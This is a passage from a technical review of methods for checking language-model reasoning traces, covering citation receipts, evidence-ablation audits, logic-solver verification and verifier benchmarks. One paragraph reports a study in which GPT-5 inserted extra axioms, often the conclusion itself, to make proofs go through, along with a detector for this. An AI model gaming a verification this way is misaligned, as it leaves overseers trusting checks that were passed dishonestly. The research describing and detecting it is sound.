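3. The answer addresses the question.

If a check fails, the solver gets specific feedback and can search again, as long as it has actions left.

The paper's running example is the question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The solver finds that Kane's brother is Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole and that Nicole's husband is Graham, and it answers Graham. This is correct, but it doesn't strictly follow from the claims, even if each one is perfectly sourced, because brothers can have different fathers and a stepmother can remarry. Identifiers make it easier to check each claim against its source, but they don't help check whether the answer follows from the claims.

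Using DeepSeek-R1-0528, EvidenceLoop answered 28.5% of 200 difficult questions correctly, while the same model in an ordinary search loop answered 20.5%. Verification seems to account for little of this gain. Removing it lowered the system's score for using its evidence from 25.0 to 23.5, a difference too small to trust on 200 questions. The search score also fell, from 71.5 to 68.6, but removing the stored evidence lowered that score further, to 63.0.

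An identifier shows where a passage is, but the solver can still misquote it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks quotations without a language model. Each claim comes with a receipt that records the document, the start and end positions of the passage, the quoted words and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. A program reads the passage again and rejects the receipt if anything differs. The receipt also records the claim's exact wording and position, because otherwise somebody could move a genuine citation to an unrelated claim. The program caught 99% of such moves, compared with 18% for a system that kept its citations and its activity log separately.

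In another test they took 16 valid receipts and damaged each one in nine ways, for example by altering the quotation or substituting another version of the document. The program rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They also tried 16 claims that used the same words as a genuine passage but were not supported by it, and the program accepted every one. It counted a claim as supported if at least half of the claim's words appeared in the passage. "None of the forty had stomach pain" would pass against the ibuprofen report, since it shares six of its seven words with "Six of the forty had stomach pain".

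Hu and colleagues expected this failure, and they check the quotation separately from judging whether it supports the claim. On 20 hand-picked cases, a word-overlap rule accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. A stricter rule that also compared numbers and names and looked for contradictions accepted none of them. Both rules accepted 8 of the 9 supported claims. On 384 pairs with independent labels, the stricter rule still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims. It is sensible to run the quotation check first, because it is exact and takes little compute, and have a model judge support only for the quotations that pass.

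### Removing the passage and asking again

When a model approves a claim and supports it with a genuine quotation, its verdict may depend on the quoted passage or on what it learned in training. One way to find out is to delete the passage and run the check again. If the verdict depended on the passage, it should change.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that check facts. A model labels a claim and cites sentences as evidence. The researchers remove those sentences and ask again, repeating the process with whatever the model cites next. Once the evidence is gone, the right answer is "not enough information", but the models often kept their verdicts. In one example, Llama 3 8B first cited a sentence that supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.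 After the researchers removed it, the model gave the same verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

They measure the immediate effect as 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is accuracy with all the evidence and *a*₁ is accuracy, against the original labels, after the first removal. If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.25, and a model that relied entirely on the passages it cited would score close to 1. A low score after one round doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence, because it may have cited the wrong sentence, or another sentence may support the claim equally well, so they repeat the removal. Verdicts that stay the same after several rounds are more likely to come from the model's own knowledge.

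Deng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of examples, one that included the evidence and kept the usual label, and one that omitted the evidence and was labeled "not enough information". Models trained this way depended more on the evidence than models with standard training. The method requires a complete list of the supporting sentences, since otherwise it would penalize a model for using one that the annotators had missed. Deng and colleagues therefore used three other models to search for more supporting sentences and kept those that a majority chose.

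Karim and colleagues measure the effect of removal on each claim in a trace. They replace the text of the passages that the claim cites with a marker for redacted text, and leave everything else in place. For claim *i*, *p*₀,ᵢ is the verifier's probability that the claim is entailed without those passages, *p*₁,ᵢ is the probability with them, and *o*ᵢ is the solver's stated confidence. They then compute how much evidence this confidence requires and how much the passages supply:

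ReqBitsᵢ = KL(Ber(*o*ᵢ) ‖ Ber(*p*₀,ᵢ))

ObsBitsᵢ = KL(Ber(*p*₁,ᵢ) ‖ Ber(*p*₀,ᵢ))

Ber(*a*) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability *a* of yes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. In bits, it is

KL(Ber(*a*) ‖ Ber(*b*)) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

If the observed bits are fewer than the required bits, the passages do not justify the confidence, and the audit flags the claim.

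Suppose the solver claims a confidence of 0.95, and the verifier gives the claim a probability of 0.60 without the passage and 0.70 with it:

ReqBits = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.63 − 0.15 = 0.48

ObsBits = 0.70 log₂(0.70/0.60) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.40) ≈ 0.16 − 0.12 ≈ 0.03

The passage supplies about a fifteenth of the evidence that the solver's confidence requires. A system that checked only whether the probability was above one half would accept the claim at 0.70 and attribute it to the passage, although the verifier already assigned the claim 0.60 without the passage. That 0.60 must come from the verifier's own knowledge or from the rest of the premise. Removing the whole premise would show which.

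The comparison of the two numbers can mislead, as three more invented cases show:

| Case | Claimed | Without passage | With passage | Required bits | Observed bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage provides the support | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 3.82 | 4.00 | Pass |
| The verifier already believes the claim | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| The passage contradicts the claim | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.79 | Pass |

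In the second case, the claim passes even though the passage contributes nothing, because a verifier that already gives the claim a high probability requires no evidence. The test ought to expose such a verifier, so an auditor has to check *p*₀ itself or require a minimum number of observed bits. In the third case, the claim passes because the formula measures the size of a change but not its direction. The separate label "contradicted" should catch this case.

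Karim and colleagues tested the audit on the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY, with Llama 3.1 8B and a fixed target of 0.75 in place of the solver's confidence. They removed the evidence in several ways, such as deleting or masking it, and a trace had to pass under all of them. The 21% of traces that passed had the right answer 83% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The audit can therefore pick out answers that deserve more trust, but most of the traces it flagged also had the right answer.

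The verifier's average probability with no evidence was only 0.04 in this test, which could mean that it relied little on its own knowledge. But Karim and colleagues note that a marker for missing text tends to lower the probability, so a verifier may still use its own knowledge when a passage is present, even if it doesn't when the evidence is marked as missing.

### When the deciding fact is not in the premise

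Some correct answers depend on a fact that the premise doesn't contain, such as the standard dose in CARENLI's fludarabine case. The statement there predicts remission and longer survival, and the trace that rejects it splits into five claims:

| Claim | Rests on | Judged against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient receives 120 mg/m² a day for 14 days. | The premise | Supported |
| 2. The standard course is 25 mg/m² a day for five days. | Nothing cited | Absent |
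| 3. The patient's daily dose is about five times the standard, and the course is longer. | Claims 1 and 2 | Follows if claim 2 is allowed |
| 4. Such a dose is severely toxic in elderly patients. | Nothing cited | Absent |
| 5. The statement is contradicted. | Claims 3 and 4 | Follows if claims 2 and 4 are allowed |

Under Pham and colleagues' strict rule, claims 2 and 4 fail, and so do claims 3 and 5, which depend on them. That leaves a dose with nothing to compare it to, so the label would be neutral. Jullien and colleagues, however, treat contradiction as the correct label. Their formal account of compositional problems assumes knowledge of therapeutic ranges and dosing schedules. Another item needs the same knowledge. In it, a man with rheumatoid arthritis takes 100 mg of oral methotrexate daily, and the premise again doesn't state a normal dose.

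The verifier's prompt for these problems is inconsistent about such knowledge. The fact check allows accepted clinical regularities, which would include a standard dose, but the pattern check includes the instruction to "avoid external facts", which would exclude it. A verifier that followed both could mark the facts correct and the pattern incorrect because of the same claim. If the refiner then deleted the standard dose, its rule for unspecified factors would produce the label "neutral", and the audit would replace a correct overdose warning with "cannot tell".

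The lenient reading keeps the warning but leaves claim 2 without a real check. There is no passage to quote or remove, so the verifier can only compare the solver's figure with what it learned in training. If both models learned the same wrong dose, the verifier will approve the error.

Whoever runs the audit can avoid this choice by supplying the background as a second document, such as the drug's prescribing information, with its own identifiers. Claim 2 would then be labeled "supported by the reference" instead of "absent", and a reader could see that the answer depends on something outside the patient's record. The quotation check and the removal test would also work on the reference. Somebody has to choose the reference and keep it up to date, which is practical for drug doses but much harder for the looser medical knowledge in claim 4.

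## Checking steps with logic solvers and programs

In most of the systems described so far, a language model judges whether one claim supports another. A *logic solver* can make some of these judgements exactly. It is an ordinary program, unrelated to the solver that writes the trace. It takes a set of formulas and tries either to find values that make them all true or to prove that no such values exist.

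This is enough to test a claim. Facts entail a claim if they cannot all be true while the claim is false, so the program adds the negation of the claim to the facts and looks for values that fit. In the ibuprofen example, if *k* is the number of the ten participants over 65 who had stomach pain, the report establishes only that

0 ≤ *k* ≤ 6,

and the statement that most of the older participants had no pain is 10 − *k* > 5. The program finds that *k* = 6 makes the statement false and *k* = 0 makes it true, so the label is neutral. The solver in the earlier example skipped this check. A logic solver carries it out every time, and a reader can confirm the counterexample by hand.

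The drawback is that the program needs the report and the statement as formulas, and in practice a language model writes them. If the model wrote the statement as 40 − 6 > 20, which is about all the participants, the program would correctly prove that formula, but the statement would get the wrong label.

### How VeriCoT tests a step

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) apply this test to whole reasoning traces. Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a set *K* of accepted formulas, which is empty at the start. The symbol ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not". For each step of the trace, in order:

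1. A language model translates the step into a formula *F*. If several attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
2. The logic solver tests whether *K* ⊨ ¬*F*. If so, the step contradicts what came before.
3. The logic solver tests whether *K* ⊨ *F*. If so, the step passes and *F* joins *K*.
4. If neither holds, a language model looks for a missing premise *P* in the question, the document or common sense, and translates that too. VeriCoT discards any premise that conflicts with *K*. If *K* and *P* together entail *F*, the step passes and both formulas join *K*. Otherwise the step is ungrounded.
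5. As an option, a language model judges the new premises. It compares those from the document with the document, and decides whether those from common sense are acceptable.

In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. A child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.

| Step in the trace | Formula, simplified | What supports it |
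|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005, and Charlie lives with his parent Bob | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense: age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | For all *x*: if age(*x*, 2023) ≤ 18 and *x* lives with a parent, *x* qualifies | The document's rule for children under 21 |
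| Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(Charlie) | The first three steps |

The third step would fail a quotation check, because the document has 21 where the trace has 18. It passes here because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. VeriCoT also has the advantage of writing down a premise the trace never mentioned, as it does in the second step. In CARENLI's fludarabine case, VeriCoT would list the standard dose as a premise marked as common sense, and a doctor could check it.

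Suppose the second step were "Charlie is at most 15". The premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 2023 − 2005 = 18, and an age of 15 or less is within that limit. As the formulas stand, the step would pass the contradiction test, fail the entailment test and be classed as ungrounded, although Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise. VeriCoT would also need a lower limit to find a contradiction. For example, a premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one would make Charlie at least 17.

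The step would fail under either label. The greater danger is in stage 4, where a model looks for a premise that makes the step provable and could propose "Charlie is at most 15". Without the lower limit, nothing in *K* conflicts with this premise, and it entails the step, so the logic solver would accept it and only the optional judge could reject it.

Something similar happens in one of the paper's own examples, where one step in the trace is that a section of US tax law covers all agricultural labour. To support this step, the model supplies a "commonsense" premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The premise has the same formula as the step, so the step passes by following from itself.

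### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (artificial puzzles made of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). A trace passes only if every step does. These are the results before any revision:

| Test set | Traces | Passed | Right answers among passes | Right answers overall | Share of right answers left unverified |
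|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 44% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 74% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 84% |

On the puzzles, passing the check helps predict whether a trace's answer is right. Traces that passed had the right answer 94% of the time, compared with about 61% for those that failed. On BioASQ the figures are about 84% and 80%, but only about 86 traces passed, so the difference could be chance. The gap on SARA is larger, at about 87% compared with 79%, but only about 56 traces passed.

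A trace that reaches the right answer may still contain a real error, so VeriCoT isn't always wrong to reject it. Feng and colleagues compared the verdicts with final answers, not with labelled steps, so these figures don't distinguish sound traces that VeriCoT rejected from flawed ones that happened to reach the right answer.

Ungrounded steps were the most common failure. In a ProofWriter example, the solver wrote that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". The second half is false because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labelled the step ungrounded rather than contradictory because a model had not yet translated the fact about the rabbit into *K*, as no earlier step had needed it. The contradiction test covers only the part of the document that a model has already translated into formulas.

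Steps are also often untranslatable because VeriCoT's logic can't express them. For example, one SARA trace contained the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the logic has no way to express "might". A careful model that expresses uncertainty can therefore fail a check that a more confident one would pass.

Most passes depend on premises that a model supplied. Without stage 4, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. On BioASQ, the judge found that 87.3% of the premises attributed to the abstracts were actually in them. If a trace used five such premises and the errors were independent, all five would be in the abstracts only about half the time (0.873⁵ ≈ 0.51).

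All these results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model. Current models probably make fewer translation mistakes but would still have to supply the premises. Feng and colleagues also use the failures to revise traces and train models.

### Strict checks reject sound steps

Labelled steps make it possible to measure the drawbacks of a strict check. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2025) provides 5,194 steps labelled for validity and grounding. It also introduces VANESSA, a verifier with adjustable strictness.

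VANESSA uses fixed grammatical rules to split sentences at words such as "and", "if" and "every" into simple sentences, which it doesn't break down further. In its strictest mode, one simple sentence supports another only if the two are identical. In its looser mode, a language model checks whether one implies the other, so "the game is selected in the Top List" can support "the game is in the Top List".

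The next table covers 606 steps that Llama 3 wrote for FOLIO, a set of logic problems in varied English. Precision is the share of approved steps that were valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the method approved. Since 67% of the steps were valid, approving everything would give a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, identical sentences only | 0.97 | 0.26 |
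| LINC, in which a model translates the step into logic | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| VANESSA, with Llama 3 comparing simple sentences | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 judging the whole step | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Modes that give more of the work to a language model approve more valid steps and more invalid ones. The strictest mode rejected about three-quarters of the valid steps. The cause seems to be wording rather than difficult logic, because the same mode had a precision and recall of 1.0 on ProofWriter steps when the only errors were added negations. Those steps use a small vocabulary and short sentences.

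In the looser mode, VANESSA can approve invalid arguments, which the logic was supposed to prevent. In one trace, the premises were that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and the conclusion was that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. VANESSA approved this invalid argument because its language model had classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as implying "Djokovic is a professional tennis player". Sadeddine and Suchanek suggest that the model had learned in training that the conclusion was true.

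Another problem with standard logic is that contradictory facts entail everything, so if two facts in the premise conflict, every step passes. Sadeddine and Suchanek wrote restricted rules of inference to prevent this and some odd results about "if". Replacing these rules with a conventional logic solver lowered the precision of the looser mode from 0.81 to 0.69.

This matters for CARENLI's epistemic problems, whose premises deliberately contain conflicting reports. VeriCoT avoids contradictions by discarding any premise that conflicts with *K*, but that favours whichever report comes first. If a model translated both reports as plain facts, a trace that started from the physician's report of a pulled muscle could lead VeriCoT to discard the report of an infection. The translation has to record who made each report, so that a rule like CARENLI's ranking of sources can be used to choose between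 them.

### Calculating some steps and judging the rest

Few traces consist entirely of logical or numerical steps. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) use a program to check the steps it can calculate and a language model to audit the rest. First, a model rewrites the trace in a fixed format that gives each step a type and lists the facts and earlier steps it uses. In the ibuprofen trace, "34 had none" would become the calculation `no_pain = 40 - 6`, with a recorded result of 34.

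| Part of the trace | Checked by |
|---|---|
| References to facts and earlier steps | Program |
| Calculations | Program, which repeats them and compares the results |
| Constraints, such as a square that a robot must not enter | Program if the constraint is a formula, otherwise a model |
| Assumptions and deductions | Model |
| Whether the conclusion follows from the steps | Model |

The program's share depends on the subject. It did 81% of the calculation checks on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, 62 to 71% on tasks where a robot has to cross a grid, and 3% on CLUTRR, where the task is to work out how two people in a story are related.

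The table below gives the results when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the traces and did the translating and auditing. In Chain-of-Verification, the comparison method, a model drafts questions to check its own answer.

| Task | Items | No checking | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 300 | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| CLUTRR | 1,048 stated | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

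The AIME improvement is two problems, from 25 to 27, while the planning result is much stronger. On CLUTRR, VeryTrace did no better than the simpler method, which is expected because the task involves little calculation. The size of that test is also unclear, since all the CLUTRR percentages in the main comparison fit a sample of 300. VeryTrace's scores include up to five rounds of verification and correction, so they reflect the effect of correction as well as checking.

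In another version, Zhong and colleagues had a model do the calculation and constraint checks instead of the program. The number of correct answers fell from 27 to 25 on AIME and from 271 to 260 on planning. Most of the planning improvement remained without the program, so writing the steps in a fixed format and pointing to specific errors probably contributed more than exact calculation. When tested on its own as a verifier of solutions to school mathematics problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

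A model that translates a problem and a reasoning trace together may leave out a rule that the trace breaks, to make the trace consistent. VeryTrace therefore has one model extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem without seeing the trace, and only then has a model translate the trace. But the prompt for the second stage partly undoes this by instructing the model to add any further assumptions stated in the trace to the extracted ones. The auditor can then end up checking an assumption that the solver invented against a context that already includes it.

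### Written rules, translated once

When many questions depend on the same document, a system can translate the document once, and people can check the translation before anyone relies on it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes ARc, a system of this kind that Amazon researchers built for documents such as refund policies. One part of ARc turns the policy into rules. The other has three language models translate each answer separately, and by default it gives a verdict only if the three translations agree.

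In their example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credit, which costs 60 cents per dollar, but anyone who uses credit gets at most 25% off. Visitors pay a 10% tax on what they spend. A chatbot tells a visitor over 65 that $35.40 isn't enough for a low-season ticket.

| | No credit | $15 of credit |
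|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.13 ($9 for the credit and $23.13 in cash) |
| Money spent with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot is wrong because the visitor can get in by buying credit. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved its answer. Opus reasoned that a smaller discount must make the ticket more expensive and did not work out the cost with credit. ARc's logic solver found the combination in the right-hand column.

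ARc's verdict was that the chatbot's answer could be true or false, depending on unstated facts. This is too mild, because the visitor asked whether she *can* visit, and buying credit is her choice, but the translation treats the amount of credit as an unknown fact about her. The verdict still prevents approval, which matters most in this use.

The main test used 522 pairs of questions and answers about short policies, without human help. Bayless and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.2%, which they define as

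1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all answers checked).

ARc approved 176 answers in 1,566 checks, and 13 of those approvals (7.4%) were wrong. This error rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust an approval than the share of checks without a wrong approval (99.2%), because a checker that rejected everything would score 100% on that measure. ARc approved only 15.6% of the valid answers.

Requiring three models' translations to agree roughly halved the number of answers ARc approved, but did not lower the share of approvals that were wrong. With a single translation, ARc approved 354 answers, of which 22 (6.2%) were wrong. The models may all make the same mistake, and they all work from the same translated policy, which may itself be wrong.

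Human checking of the policy seems to help more. For an airline's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and approvals of valid answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The test is small, and the reviewers had used some of the items while making their corrections. One mistake they fixed shows why long documents are difficult. The policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and gives exceptions later. The automatic translation made the first rule absolute, so it conflicted with the later rule that passengers denied boarding get a refund.

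### Errors in the translation

A logic solver proves statements about formulas. In all these systems except VANESSA, a language model wrote the formula for each step, and in VeriCoT it often wrote the supporting premise as well. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system therefore cannot guarantee that the original trace is correct.

The program detects some translation errors automatically. If a formula lacks a bracket, it returns an error message and the model tries again. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) write that this kind of repair has largely solved syntax errors, but that errors of meaning are still a major obstacle. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives examples. A model may write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a logic solver treats as unrelated. It may also leave out "for all", or add a premise that isn't in the text. Mismatched names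 tend to make sound steps fail, while an added premise can make unsound steps pass.

Ordinary sentences can also be ambiguous. The rule in Charlie's case is that a child qualifies *if* they are under 21 and live with their parent. Taken literally, it leaves open whether a 22-year-old could qualify in some other way, but most readers would take *if* to mean *only if*. A trace that concludes "Dana is 22, so she does not qualify" passes only under the second reading, and the logic solver cannot determine which reading the rule's author intended.

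A translation can even hide a contradiction. One BioASQ trace in the VeriCoT paper concerns channels in cell membranes, and VeriCoT rejected its first version. The revised version passed, although its formulas include these four claims:

- Cx43 channels let large molecules through.
- Every Cx43 channel is a connexin hemichannel.
- Only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of mass) can pass through a connexin hemichannel.
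- Large molecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons.

These formulas conflict if at least one Cx43 channel and one large molecule exist. But no formula states that a large molecule exists, so the logic solver can make all four true by assuming there are none. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found comparable faults when models translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A review of 145 rejected translations from seven systems classified 132 as translation errors. Many were plain mistakes, including statements that are true whatever the original meant and assumptions that can never hold.

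A translation can also correct a mistake that it should preserve, in which case the verifier would approve a different proof from the one that was written. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) present a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns feedback. They note that translation systems usually aim to produce Lean code that compiles. Their system must also avoid silently repairing flawed arguments, because students could not otherwise tell whether it had correctly interpreted and checked their reasoning.

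*Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, by Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), examines whether models alter a problem's translation into formal logic to get a proof. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, they found no sign that it systematically altered the translation to get a proof. They then fixed the translation first and had the model write the proof separately. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added 107 axioms that were not in the fixed translation. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. A simple program can catch added axioms by comparing the axioms used in the proof with those in the fixed translation.

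DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed a translation once it was fixed, but its original translation was sometimes wrong. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. The proof was valid and the two versions matched, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Kim and colleagues also used a language model to look for unfaithful translations, but it missed some.

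To catch translation mistakes, *SymDiag* (2026) translates both the original step and a stricter restatement of it, then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two results before the logic solver runs. Like ARc's three translations, this finds only mistakes on which the versions differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a system that translates again if the verdict on the final conclusion contradicts the known right answer. This is impossible in ordinary use, where nobody has the answer, and it can favour translations that make a flawed trace look sound.

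People can check a translation into logic if the system turns the formulas back into ordinary language. LeanSide does this with a language model, which could make a faulty formula sound like the original sentence. ARc uses fixed templates such as "if … then …", so any mistake in the formula also appears in the English. This works well for a short refund policy, but a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take a person much longer to check.

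## Errors a verifier catches and errors it misses

A verifier, whether a language model or a logic solver, works from the reasoning trace and the premise. It can catch an invented number because the number is in the trace but not in the premise. It has much less evidence of an error when the trace omits an important fact, when the premise itself is wrong, or when the trace doesn't record how the model being checked reached its answer.

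The examples below use the ibuprofen report, in which forty adults took the drug for two weeks. Ten were over 65, and six of the forty had stomach pain. The ratings assume a verifier that doesn't share the solver's weaknesses.

| Error | Example | Visibility to a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Four participants left the trial early." | High: nothing in the report supports it |
| Contradiction of the premise | "The trial lasted two months." | High, though a verifier may call it unsupported instead of contradicted |
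| Misread number | "Sixteen of the forty had stomach pain." | High if the verifier compares the number with its source |
| Invalid inference | "Six of the forty had stomach pain, so ibuprofen causes stomach pain." | Medium: the fact is right, so the verifier has to judge the "so" |
| Skipped check | "Thirty-four of the forty had no pain, so most participants over 65 had none." | Medium with a schema, lower without one |
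| Relevant evidence left out | A footnote adds that another 20 participants had stomach pain a week later, and the trace ignores it. | Low: the trace contains no false sentence about the footnote |
| False premise | "Six participants had stomach pain", where the report has a misprint for sixteen | None from the premise alone, unless the error is impossible or conflicts with something else in it |
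| Hidden cause | A sound count from a model that had already guessed the label from the wording | None from the text alone |

### Facts and logic in REVEAL

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL that separates errors of fact from errors of logic. Three language models, including GPT-3, wrote 1,002 step-by-step answers to 704 questions about general knowledge, sports and rough numerical estimates. Annotators then labelled the 3,360 steps in three ways:

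- *Relevance*: whether the step helps to answer the question.
- *Attribution*: whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports the facts in the step, partly supports them, contradicts them or does neither.
- *Logical correctness*: whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

The annotators judged logic on the assumption that every stated fact was true. In one example, a trace lists populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and its conclusion is that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct.

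Almost all steps (98.6%) were relevant, but 77.3% of answers had at least one step whose facts were not fully supported, and 18.5% had a logical error. The 77.3% figure overstates how often the models were wrong, because they answered from memory and Jacovi and colleagues searched for evidence afterwards. Of 40 unsupported steps the researchers examined, 21 were true. The labels are also less certain than these percentages imply. Agreement between annotators was only 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers set aside the 18% of answers with the least agreement.

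They then tested five verifiers on both tasks. The table gives the usual score, F1, out of 100, for finding the bad items. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high. The first row shows what a verifier would score by flagging everything, calculated from the share of bad items in each test (76% for facts and 20% for logic).

| Verifier | Claims without full support | Illogical steps |
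|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 86 | 33 |
| Flan-UL2, 20B | 70.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3 | 88.3 | 32.2 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540B | 91.3 | 47.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 91.9 | 64.9 |
| T5 classifier trained on natural language inference | 93.8 | 37.1 |

The gap between the columns is partly due to base rates, because bad items are easier to find when most items are bad. But logic was still harder to check than facts, since every verifier scored lower on it when the researchers averaged F1 over good and bad items. GPT-3 did no better at finding illogical steps than a verifier that flagged every step. The T5 classifier was the best of the five at facts and among the worst at logic, so training on pairs of simple sentences didn't make it good at judging logic. The prompted models were biased toward calling steps logically correct.

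Jacovi and colleagues identify contradictions as the other weak point. When verifiers had to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, PaLM-2-L's average F1 fell from 85.9 to 70.7 and GPT-3's from 81.4 to 51.3. Only 6% of the items were contradictions, so a few mistakes on them lowered the average a lot. A verifier that confuses the two still rejects the claim, but it may cause the refiner to look for a source for a contradicted claim such as "the trial lasted two months".

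### What newer models have changed

The verifiers in REVEAL are several generations old. The closest recent test is GRACE, a benchmark by Pham and colleagues. It has one set of tasks where models mostly mishandle facts and another where they mostly make bad inferences. The table shows F1 scores for telling good steps from bad ones, averaged over the two datasets in each set. The last column is the score for also naming the kind of error.

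| Verifier | Fact tasks | Logic tasks | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 37.3 | 26.9 |

Strong verifiers are no longer consistently weak at logic, although the small Llama still is. This may be partly because the logic tasks have short premises, with a median of 128 words, while the fact tasks have a median of 1,562 words spread over several passages. GRACE's scores aren't comparable with REVEAL's, because automatic judges disagreed about GRACE's test traces.

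Naming the error is still difficult. Some errors depend on one word, as when a passage links "almost all" advances in genetics to ethical dilemmas and the solver writes "every advance". Pham and colleagues don't give detection rates for each kind of error, but they found that listing the kinds in the verifier's prompt, which takes almost no effort, helps. Without the list, Gemma's overall score fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7.

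High scores on easy problems don't carry over to hard ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of answers to recent, open-ended mathematics problems, with steps that people spent more than 500 hours labelling. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the best models of this type scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on *Hard2Verify*, using a balanced version of F1. Newer verifiers may do better, but they need testing on problems as hard as the ones they will check.

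Planted errors can make a verifier look better than it is. The clinical verifier in *EviGen* (2026) scored 0.978 on a measure where 1 means ranking every sound step above every flawed one. The researchers created the flawed steps deliberately, for example by changing the sign or size of a number, so the score applies only to planted errors. For traces with natural errors, they had no expert labels and relied on another model's judgement.

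Natural errors often involve no false arithmetic. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that checks the equations in mathematical traces, and 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. For example, the solver had misread the question or followed a wrong plan, but calculated correctly. The program flagged traces with wrong plans less often than correct traces. The trace about participants over 65 would pass such a check, because 40 − 6 is 34.

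Even when a verifier rejects a step, the mistake may be in an earlier one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a bad step can look plausible until its consequences appear. In an example from *SAFE* (2026), an early unsupported step causes the solver to lose track of a question about a film title and answer with the director's name.

### What claim-verification benchmarks test

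Published scores for verifiers often come from benchmarks in which each item is a single claim and a document. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied the reasoning behind 30,400 such items from LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine datasets. GPT-4o mini wrote a trace and a verdict for each item, and the researchers kept the 24,100 traces whose verdict matched the official label. After reading 1,000 samples, they sorted the reasoning into six patterns:

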